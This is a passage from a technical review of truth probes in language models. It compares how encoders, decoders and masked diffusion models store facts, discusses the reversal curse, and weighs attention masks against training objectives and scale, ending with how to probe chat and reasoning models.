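|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Forward direction only | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Both directions, relation never hidden | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Both directions, relation partly hidden | 63.2 | 83.6 |

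The rises from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream are large, but the second row is just as informative because it shows that bidirectional attention did not help carry a forward edit over to the reverse question. Guo and colleagues had to add the reverse direction explicitly, and the wording then made a further difference of 21 points in LLaDA and 11 in Dream.

For comparison, ROME's published results on reverse questions are 2.8% for GPT-J and 0.26% for Llama-2-7B, both decoders. The benchmark is also easier than free recall, because the model only has to prefer one of two names. When LLaDA and Dream wrote free answers to reworded questions after an edit, most answers were still wrong.

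### The reversal curse

Decoders have the same trouble with facts they learn in ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. This is a failure of recall rather than logic, since strong models can often work out the reverse when the fact is in the prompt.

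The first comparisons seemed to strongly favour bidirectional models. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports about 99% for BERT in the reverse direction, against nearly zero for GPT-3. But BERT only had to classify, while GPT-3 had to write the answer, and the paper says the comparison is not completely fair. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, on a task where Llama scored zero.

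Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned diffusion models and decoders on facts stated in only one direction and had all of them write the answers. These are the results for T-REx, a collection of facts about entities.

| Model | Design | Trained direction (%) | Reverse direction (%) |
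|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream-7B | masked diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | decoder | 100.0 | 0.0 |

On facts about parents and children, the diffusion models got 44 to 54% of reverse questions right, while the decoders got 0.5 to 16%. The reversal curse is therefore much weaker in the diffusion models, but still present.

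Some apparent reversal errors come from a change in wording. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and on matching questions. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time and the reverse question, "Who is B's child?", 46.7%. But it got only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question. Here changing the wording lowered accuracy more than changing the direction did, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that the words of the relation are part of the lookup.

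### The mask or the objective

Next-token prediction gives a simple explanation for the curse. For a text that consists of A and then B, a decoder learns

$$p(A,B)=p(A)\,p(B\mid A)$$

The joint probability also equals $p(B)\,p(A\mid B)$, but training doesn't make the model good at predicting A from B. On this account, the problem is what the model has to predict, not the causal mask itself.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, compared training objectives on invented pairs of keys and values. Next-token prediction got 100% in the forward direction and 0% in reverse. Masked training with a fixed share of hidden tokens, as in BERT, got 21% forward and 22% in reverse. When the share varied at random between none and all of the tokens, as in a diffusion model, accuracy was 100% in both directions. The main results use a different architecture for each objective,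 but Kitouni and colleagues found consistent results with a single architecture.

BERT's objective removed the difference between directions but left recall poor in both, so bidirectional attention was not enough for good recall. One reason is that the objective may never hide the whole of a long name at once. Varying the share of hidden tokens helped much less on real text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, small models trained this way scored 7.9% in the reverse direction, compared with 4.3% for next-token prediction.

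Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed that bidirectional attention isn't necessary either. They kept a decoder's causal mask but put a copy of each training sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. If the copy hid A and showed B, the decoder had already seen B when it had to predict A. Reverse accuracy rose from near zero to 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0% on three datasets. Models with bidirectional attention and masked training scored 100%, 60.2% and 86.4%. When training never hid A, reverse accuracy fell to 0% with both approaches.

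Changing the training data can have a similar effect. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained decoders on normal text and on reversed text that kept names intact. This greatly improved performance on reverse questions. In Kitouni and colleagues' test, reversing the text token by token didn't help, because it also scrambled the names.

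Most of the evidence thus points to the objective, but Jeon and colleagues show that it can't be the whole explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to predict A from a B on its right. In the reverse question, B is on the left. In a transformer with one attention layer, B's contribution to the score for A at the blank is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports A, regardless of the two words' positions, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from the blank at position $i$ to B at position $j$. Masked training raises $Y_{A,B}$, which the model can then use to answer the reverse question. Training a decoder on "A is B" raises only $Y_{B,A}$, a separate number.

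This works only if position affects attention but not the stored support, and that depends on how the model represents word order. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on ten-token sequences in the forward order only, using three methods of representing position. All three scored at least 98% in the forward direction, but reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned position vectors like BERT's, 43.1% with the rotary method that LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with ALiBi. Results for diffusion models may therefore not carry over to BERT, even though both use bidirectional attention and learn to fill in masks.

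A masked model that answers in both directions may store each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that such a model's states for "A is B" and for the reverse were far apart, with no consistent linear relation between them. This fits Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate even in a masked model. The model can learn both from one sentence because training sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

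### Where a probe would find the fact

The best position to probe for a fact depends on the model's design and the prompt's wording. In a decoder given "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" can support many answers about the company, and the particular answer appears at the last token, in the middle or upper layers. In LLaDA, the state at "Music" may already be specific to ownership after the first layer, while the masked position is informative only in layers near the top.

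Guo and colleagues tested this kind of readout by using the state at each entity in a question to search 5,528 short texts, each stating one fact. The questions and texts had no masks, so the result is also relevant to probes on complete statements. For questions about two entities, searching with each entity's state separately found both facts in up to 41.9% of cases, compared with at most 3.1% for methods that compressed the whole question into one vector. When Guo and colleagues removed what the relation's words had contributed in the first layer, the search still found the right entity every time, but which of its four facts it returned was random.

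A probe at entity positions in such a model should therefore be trained on several wordings of each relation, or it may learn one wording and miss the same fact when it is worded differently. In a decoder, this applies only to wording that comes before the entity.

The reversal curse may matter less for truth probes than for recall. Suppose a decoder has learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", but only from text that gives her name first. It may be unable to complete "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", because it has learned no link from the film to her name. But once her name is in the text, the model can use it to retrieve the film she directed and compare that with the film in the sentence. A probe after the full stop could then classify the sentence as true, even if the model could not have supplied the name.

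The published results for ROME provide weak evidence of this. After the edits, Llama-2-7B produced the right answer to 0.26% of reverse questions but said "yes" to 40.8% of questions that stated the reversed fact in full. Guo and colleagues warn that the 40.8% may be inflated, because nobody measured how often the model said "yes" before the edits, and LLaDA said "yes" to 30.6% of similar questions. Training a decoder on facts in one direction and probing it on true and false reversed statements would settle the question.

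## Is it the design, the training objective or the scale?

The reversal curse seems to depend more on what a model learned to predict than on its causal mask. The training objective may also matter more than the mask for the differences between probes on encoders and decoders, but model size, fine-tuning or even prompt format could cause them too. All of these factors varied at once in Burns and colleagues' 2022 comparison of six models.

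### What else varied in the 2022 comparison

GPT-J, the only pure decoder, had the lowest CCS accuracy. The table lists the other differences that could have affected the ranking.

| What varied | How it varied | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-J has 6 billion parameters. The encoders are smaller (DeBERTa's largest version has about 1.5 billion), and T5 comes in sizes up to 11 billion. | against the encoders, possibly for T5 and its relatives |
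| Pretraining data | Each family learned from its own collection of text. | unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Both encoders had training in inference, and UnifiedQA and T0 in answering questions. GPT-J had neither. | against GPT-J |
| Exposure to the test datasets | UnifiedQA had trained on one of the ten, and T0 on nine. | for UnifiedQA and T0 |
| Choice of states | The encoder-decoders offered two halves to read, and the comparison used the one with the lower CCS loss. | for the encoder-decoders |
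| Input format | A separator token came before the answer in encoders, a line break in GPT-J and a space in T5. | unknown |

Size can't explain why DeBERTa did so much better than GPT-J, because DeBERTa is the smaller model. It might explain part of T5's lead over GPT-J, and why RoBERTa did so badly for an encoder.

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem. Learning to judge whether one sentence implies another is good practice for judging whether an answer fits a question, and two of the ten test datasets, RTE and QNLI, are inference tasks. The effect could be large. UnifiedQA has the same architecture as T5 plus extra training in answering questions, and its CCS accuracy was 10.6 points higher than T5's, which is more than T5's 9.8-point lead over GPT-J. UnifiedQA's exposure to one of the test datasets doesn't explain this gap, since even a 30-point gain on that dataset would add only 3 points to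 the average.

The choice of states probably mattered less, at least for UnifiedQA, where encoder and decoder states gave almost the same accuracy. But the differences in size and fine-tuning alone make the ranking of the six models very weak evidence about design.

### Matched pairs of encoders and decoders

Weller and colleagues built their paired models, the Ettin suite, to remove these differences. The suite has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same layers, training text and recipe, and differ only in attention mask and training objective. The team trained each model on 2 trillion tokens, except the two largest, which each got a third as many.

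They also trained each finished model for up to 50 billion more tokens with the opposite mask and objective. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, after fine-tuning on that task.

| Parameters | Encoder (%) | Encoder retrained as decoder (%) | Decoder retrained as encoder (%) | Decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
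| 32 million | 83.4 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 89.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 |

The encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3%, against 89.0% for the billion-parameter decoder retrained as an encoder. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the larger model was trained on less text. But when the encoder and the retrained decoder both had 400 million parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, the gap was wider, at 3.7 points.

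The more surprising result is in the two middle columns, where the model that started as an encoder and ended as a decoder beat the one that went the other way at every size. If each model kept its final mask during fine-tuning, its training on the first 2 trillion tokens mattered more for MNLI than its final mask. Results from the billion-parameter models also suggest that earlier training matters. The retrained encoder beat the ordinary decoder on MMLU questions, 37.0% to 27.0%, but did much worse on school mathematics, 18.9% to 32.0%. Both models had a causal mask by then and differed only in their earlier training.

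Decoders do better at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, without any supporting text, the 400-million-parameter decoder answered 18.3% of questions correctly and the encoder 6.4%. But the encoder had to write its answer by filling in a row of three masks at the end of the prompt, which it had little training in, so its low score may reflect poor writing rather than a lack of knowledge. A truth probe could help to distinguish the two, because it doesn't require the model to write anything.

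Nobody seems to have published truth or fact probes on the Ettin models. Their MNLI scores are a poor substitute because fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the scores measure what the network can learn rather than what a probe could read from its original states. The attention mask and training objective also change together within each pair, so even a clear difference in probe results would not show which of the two was responsible.

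### Separating the mask from the objective

Attention masks and training objectives can be combined in more than the usual ways. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) distinguishes bidirectional attention from bidirectional context, in which a prediction can use words on both sides of the predicted word. BERT has both and GPT has neither. A prefix language model has only bidirectional attention, which it uses to process the opening of a text before generating the rest from left to right.

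*CM3* (2022) describes a model that is trained to restore missing text but has a causal mask. Its training moves a stretch of text to the end of the document and leaves a placeholder, so the model has read what came before and after the missing words by the time it has to write them. *WeDLM* (2025) uses a similar reordering to run a diffusion model under a causal mask, and states that restoring hidden words does not require bidirectional attention.

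Reordering the words changes which ones a causal model can use to restore a hidden word. *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2019) trained one model to restore hidden words under several masks, including a causal one, without moving the words. If the third word of four is hidden, then under the causal mask the model has to guess it from the first two. This is much closer to next-token prediction on a few selected words than to BERT's task.

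Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, some on next-token prediction, some on masked language modelling and some on both in turn. All of them used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so the attention mask at that stage can't explain any difference between them. Models pretrained with masked language modelling still did better at classifying texts and answering questions about passages. Models pretrained on next-token prediction did at least as well at labelling individual words, and they learned faster early on.

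Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the best strategy was to start with next-token prediction and switch to masking. Weller and colleagues found instead that decoders retrained as encoders still perform worse than models trained as encoders from the start. They suggest that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped training too early, at 100 billion tokens. A model learns from every token in next-token prediction but from only some in masking, so next-token prediction has an early advantage that may not last.

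The length of the second phase relative to the first could also matter. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave their decoders up to about 52 billion tokens of masked training after 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction. Ettin gave its decoder 50 billion tokens of masked training after 2 trillion of next-token prediction. A decoder may be harder to convert after twenty times as much initial training.

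LLM2Vec, a 2024 recipe by BehnamGhader and colleagues, is the best-known way of converting a decoder into an encoder. It removes the causal mask and briefly trains the model to restore hidden tokens. The model predicts each hidden token from the position before it, because a decoder has already learned to predict the next token at each position. Ettin's conversions do this too. *GPT or BERT* (2024) trains a single set of weights on both next-token and hidden-token prediction, so the network can run with or without the causal mask.

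Such models would be useful for probing because a researcher could change the mask while keeping most of the stored facts the same. However, a converted decoder needs to be compared with the same decoder trained for just as long on the same text with its causal mask still on. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra training. A decline might only mean that the model had not yet adapted to the new mask, which is one possible reason Qwen3-0.6B did worse when Rastogi and Saravia removed its causal mask.

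For facts, the closest study is Coda-Forno and colleagues' work on the reversal curse, but only one of its datasets gives a clean comparison. For that dataset, they trained all the models from scratch on invented relations between 1,000 entities. For the others, they compared BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In the clean comparison, masked training let both causal and bidirectional models solve reverse questions. Hiding A in "A is B" some of the time was nearly enough for the causal models, but the bidirectional models succeeded consistently only if training hid both A and B. The attention mask therefore seems to affect how a model learns a fact even when the final accuracy is the same.

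### How next-token prediction could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues trace truth directions in decoders to the way false statements cluster in text. They checked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles with labelled events. Only 2.1% of the events were labelled as definitely not having happened, but two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict.

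Their toy training texts have four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading improves the model's prediction of $y'$ by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

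This is 1 bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The benefit is small when falsehoods are rare, but it is zero only if all the texts are true or all are false.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages over the tokens so far. After training, $x$ and $y$ together contribute this to the average:

$$\zeta(x,y)=-\alpha_1e_x+\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y$$

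Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is its output vector, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject for which $y$ would be correct. If $y$ is correct for $x$, the first two terms point in opposite directions, as do the last two, so each pair largely cancels. If $y$ is wrong, nothing cancels and the hidden state is longer. Normalisation then divides every state by its length, so any component that was the same size in all states ends up larger when $y$ is correct, and a linear probe can read that difference.

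Suppose all four coefficients are 1, and the rest of the state has one unit for the token and one for its position. The state's squared length is 2 for a true pair. For a false pair, averaging over two tokens halves each of the four terms, so the squared length is $2+4\times\tfrac14=3$. After normalisation, the position component is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for a true pair and $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ for a false one.

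Ravfogel and colleagues then let a similar model learn its own embeddings and attention from texts that were 99% true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first pair was false. A higher share of true texts delayed this, and it never happened when all the texts were true.

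The toy model only partly matches what happens in large decoders. In Llama-3-8B, the right completion of a fact was 4.55 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones, as the toy model predicts. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at the end of training, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the surrounding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two improved together rather than in separate phases as in the toy model, and normalisation did not seem to create the separation between true and false statements. The toy model is therefore a better explanation of why a decoder would track truth than of how a large one does it.

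### Would masked training do the same?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained only left-to-right models, but the incentive should exist in masked training too. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that next-token prediction is a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden. If only $y'$ is hidden, knowing whether the first pair is correct helps a masked model in the same way it helps a decoder. The masked model can also use the second pair to predict the first.

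The useful cases would be rarer for an encoder, though. If training hides each token with probability 0.15, exactly one attribute is hidden and the other three tokens are visible in $2\times0.15\times0.85^3\approx18\%$ of the toy texts, whereas a decoder has to predict $y'$ in every toy text. An encoder might therefore need more text than a decoder before a truth direction appears.

Masked training has another incentive that next-token prediction lacks. BERT-style training replaces a tenth of the tokens it selects with random ones, and the model has to restore the originals, which requires noticing that a visible word is wrong. This incentive would exist even if false statements never clustered. But a random word is usually absurd rather than false, so the model may learn to detect words that don't fit instead of false claims.

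Decoders and masked models could also hold the information at different positions in the text. The toy decoder needs information about whether the first pair was correct by the time it reaches $x'$, just before it predicts $y'$. A masked model needs such information only at a hidden or replaced word, but researchers normally probe complete statements with nothing hidden. This mismatch doesn't always prevent probing from working, because CCS worked well on unmasked product reviews in a DeBERTa model trained only with masking. But that test was about sentiment, and nobody seems to have repeated the toy experiment with masked training.

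### Capability

Whether a model has a consistent truth direction may depend more on how capable the model is than on its attention mask or training objective. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports tests of eight Llama models, using probes trained on affirmative statements and applied to negated ones. The statements covered six topics, and a probe succeeded on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

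| Models | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Size doesn't explain everything, since Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B. The paper attributes the failures on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported to the models rather than the probes. In the same paper, probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the direction comes from pretraining.

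An AUROC of 0.5 is a low threshold for success, and the choice of layer may have affected the results. The paper probed each model at a single layer, chosen by the ratio of variances. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that this method can select too early a layer. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak for only one topic, so another layer might have worked better.

The Llama-2 models that Marks and Tegmark studied show a similar trend, however. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe was 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion one. The wording-only classifier got 0%, probably because it had learned which pairs of numbers made a true sentence, and the change of wording reversed every label. Although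 55% is close to chance, it is far above 0%, so the larger model's states evidently contain something that counteracts this effect, but not enough to make the probe reliable.

All of these models are decoders, but capability could still easily distort a comparison between designs, because the most capable language models are decoders and most encoders are small. A difference in capability would also explain the 16-point gap in CCS accuracy between DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which design can't explain because both are encoders. Capability also limits what Ettin could show. If a decoder with 7 billion parameters has no consistent truth direction, both models in a 1-billion-parameter pair may lack one too, and finding no difference between the two would tell us little about larger models.

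### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective, researchers would need to train models with all four combinations on the same text, at the same size and from the same initial weights. Voita and colleagues made a similar comparison of three objectives, but their left-to-right model also had a different mask.

| | Predict the next word | Restore hidden words |
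|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | an ordinary decoder | hidden words moved to the end, as in CM3 |
| Bidirectional attention | a prefix model that reads up to a random cut and predicts what follows | an ordinary encoder |

Let $A$ be the AUROC of a truth probe on each model, with subscripts $c$ and $b$ for causal and bidirectional attention, and $n$ and $h$ for next words and hidden words. The average effects of the mask and the objective are

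$$M=\tfrac12\left[(A_{bn}-A_{cn})+(A_{bh}-A_{ch})\right],\qquad O=\tfrac12\left[(A_{ch}-A_{cn})+(A_{bh}-A_{bn})\right]$$

Adding $M$ and $O$ gives $M+O=A_{bh}-A_{cn}$, the difference between an ordinary encoder and an ordinary decoder. Comparing a pair of Ettin models gives only this sum. If the encoder's probe scored 0.90 and the decoder's 0.80, the mask might account for the whole 0.10, or it might add 0.15 while the objective subtracts 0.05.

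The four models would also make different numbers of predictions from the same text, because an ordinary decoder predicts every token and the others predict only some. The experiment should therefore be run twice, once with equal amounts of text and once with equal numbers of predictions. Repeating it with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

For the test statements, researchers could add invented facts to the training text a known number of times, so that every model has the same chance to learn them. The statements should include negated versions and pairs such as "larger than" and "smaller than". A classifier given only the wording would provide one baseline, and a copy of each model with random weights would provide another. Training the models at several sizes would let researchers compare those that have learned similar numbers of facts, as well as those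 with the same number of parameters.

The probes should cover every token and every layer, because probing only the final token, as is usual with decoders, would miss anything a bidirectional model stores at earlier tokens. A ten-token statement in a 28-layer model gives 280 places to probe, so it is especially important to choose the place using different statements from those used to test the probe.

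If the attention mask explains the differences between models, the two bidirectional models should resemble each other, with truth readable at early tokens in both. If the training objective explains them, models that share an objective should look alike, perhaps most clearly in the last layers. If capability explains them, the differences should shrink among models that store the same number of facts.

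To test Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation, researchers could also train each model twice, once on text where false statements cluster and once on the same statements shuffled so that they don't. Shuffling should weaken the truth direction in the ordinary decoder, but the encoder's truth direction might remain if its training includes random replacements.

The smaller versions need only modest computing power. Training a 17-million-parameter Ettin model took about six days on four H100 processors, while a billion-parameter one took about forty. A first step needs no new training, because Weller and colleagues have released their models, including the retrained ones, with 236 checkpoints for each. Truth probes on these checkpoints could show whether matched encoders and decoders differ and, if so, when in training the difference appears.

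## What this means for probing frontier decoder-only models

Researchers can probe current decoders without waiting for that experiment. Whatever makes encoders different, the causal mask still limits which tokens can hold a verdict, and reading from the last layer is still risky. The work on BERT and T5 can't show how to probe decoders in the ways people now use them. Chat models write their own claims, reply to users who push back, reason at length before answering and read inputs of up to a million tokens. Most published tests use open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so their results are only a guide to how the strongest models behave.

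### Before, at and after the answer

Most truth probes read a statement that a researcher wrote. To check a chat model's own answer, the researcher also has to choose the point in the text at which to read the model's state. Suppose a user asks for the capital of South Carolina and the model replies, "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education". At the end of the question, the model has made no claim, so a probe can only predict whether the answer will be right. At "Columbia", the claim is complete. At the end of the reply, the state can draw on the question and the full reply, but it may also reflect the other claims in the sentence.

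*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues (2025) found the strongest signal of whether an answer was wrong in the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Columbia". This fits the results on written statements, where the end of the claim was usually the best place to read. In a free answer the claim can end anywhere, so the exact answer has to be located first. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and it marked the exact answer correctly 96.6% of the time.

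Reading a model's activations before it answers lets a developer act on the result in time. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) read activations from six decoders at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether their answers to TruthfulQA would contain a factual error, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.81. But a probe at this point may mostly detect how hard the question is.

### Does the probe use the question?

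Even when applied at the exact answer, a probe may not measure whether the answer fits the question. Luo and colleagues tested this on twelve Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models, including two reasoning models. They trained a probe at some layer, then stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question (such as "capital" and "South Carolina") in every layer up to that one. They call the cases where the probe's prediction flipped "question-anchored" and the rest, where it hardly changed, "answer-anchored".

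The split alone proves little, because the cases were sorted by whether the verdict flipped. Two further tests are better evidence. Replacing the key words with those of another question flipped verdicts much more often in the question-anchored cases. Removing the question and running the model on the answer alone left verdicts in the answer-anchored cases almost unchanged.

The models answered more accurately in the question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has learned the fact, and on patterns in its own answer when it hasn't. This is a problem for anyone who uses a probe's output to tell whether the model represents an answer as true. "Columbia" on its own is neither true nor false, so a probe that scores a short answer the same with or without its question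 must be detecting something other than truth.

A second probe could tell the two kinds of case apart with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93. This shows only that the difference is decodable, though Luo and colleagues call it self-awareness. They used this probe's prediction to strengthen or weaken the attention from the answer to the question, then read the resulting states. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from Llama-3-8B.

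| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Probe with adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

### The statement and the reply

When a model judges a supplied text, a probe can read either the text or the model's reply. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5. The models gave yes-or-no judgments on grammar, stereotypes, common sense, world knowledge and what characters in a story believe. The instruction came before the text, came after it, or was replaced by four worked examples.

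Across the three prompts, the accuracy of probes on the text varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way, while that of probes on the reply varied by up to 2.2 points. Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers was 0.62 for the reply and −0.15 for the text. Probes on the text can therefore find information that the reply doesn't express.

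Waldis and colleagues also put the instruction first and blocked attention to it. When no later token could attend to the instruction, answer accuracy fell by 58 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the text and 3.0 on the reply. When only the text's tokens were blocked from attending to it, answer accuracy fell by 4 points. Instruction tuning changed the text's states little but clearly increased the information in the reply's states. This agrees with the earlier finding that truth probes from the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost perfectly on its tuned version.

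Some of the contrast follows from the setup. When the instruction comes after the text, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the text's states, so only the instruction-first results can show whether the instruction changes them. The reply is only "yes" or "no", so a probe on it can succeed by detecting which word the model wrote. The probe agreed with the model's answers most closely in the early layers, where a state still mostly reflects its own word. A researcher looking for knowledge that the reply might hide should therefore probe the statement's states rather than the reply's.

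### Asking for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues found a larger effect of instructions than Waldis and colleagues did. They compared bare statements about cities with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompts gave truth directions for simple facts that were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference, and differently worded requests gave similar directions.

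The two studies are compatible, because Poulis and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its reply. An instruction can change the state that produces the answer without changing the statement's own states. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail at the end of a chat prompt that asks for a judgment, so its training prompts should have the same form as the prompts it will be used on.

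Asking for a judgment also made some directions more general. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to bare statements about cities. When the prompt asked for a judgment, the probes' average AUROC on those statements was 0.96.

But it didn't help with claims that need several steps. A probe trained on claims about two listed cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Performance began to drop at three cities. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may manage longer lists. Still, a probe that does well on simple facts may fail on claims that take several steps to evaluate.

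### Averaging over layers

HalluTracer avoids choosing a layer. At each layer $l$, it trains a linear probe on the output of one attention head at the last token of the prompt. It then averages the probes' scores $L_l$, before their conversion to probabilities, over all $m$ layers:

$$\bar L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}L_l$$

Guo, Wu and colleagues compared averaging over all layers with using the single layer that scored best on the training data. They tested six models on three collections of true and false statements, with each statement already in the prompt. Averaging did better in all 18 combinations of model and collection, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points, and raised the mean AUROC from 87.5 to 89.7. It also did better than averaging over either half of the network in all nine combinations where they tested this.

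Learning a weight for each layer did not help. The standard method applies the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark used on hidden states to the layers' scores instead. For $m$ layers, it must estimate $m(m+1)/2$ variances and covariances, which is 2,080 for a 64-layer model. With all the training data, the learned weights scored 89.6 on average, about the same as equal weights. With a sixteenth of the data, they scored 0.2 to 9.2 points lower than equal weights.

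Statement length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.56, so the probes were not just detecting length. However, each probe's training and test statements came from the same collection. Averaging across layers might work less well on new kinds of statements because it includes the early layers, where truth directions can reverse on negated statements. Training every layer's probe on both affirmative and negated statements should reduce this risk.

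### When the user replies

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it after the user sent a follow-up message. The training data included none of the test questions. In the follow-up, the user asked for the answer again, agreed, insisted on a wrong answer or supplied the right one. The table shows how well four measures separated Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones before and after the user insisted on a wrong answer.

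| Measure | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer tokens | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its answer | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The probe lost more than half its advantage over chance, while asking the model whether its answer was true worked as well as before. On Luo and colleagues' questions, asking Llama-3-8B had been close to useless. Neither method is reliably better, so researchers need to compare them on the model and material they are studying.

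Tran's explanation is that the probe follows the answer the model sticks to rather than whether that answer is right. When the user asked again and the model was still wrong, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. But the score fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4 and showed no clear pattern in two other Qwen models, so the rise is not a general property of decoders. The safer conclusion is that a probe validated on first answers also needs testing on later turns, and probably training examples from them.

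### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) probed Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as they worked through 1,500 mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the last layer predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Predictions based on the uncertainty of the next token and the length of the reasoning so far reached at most 0.59 after eight tokens.

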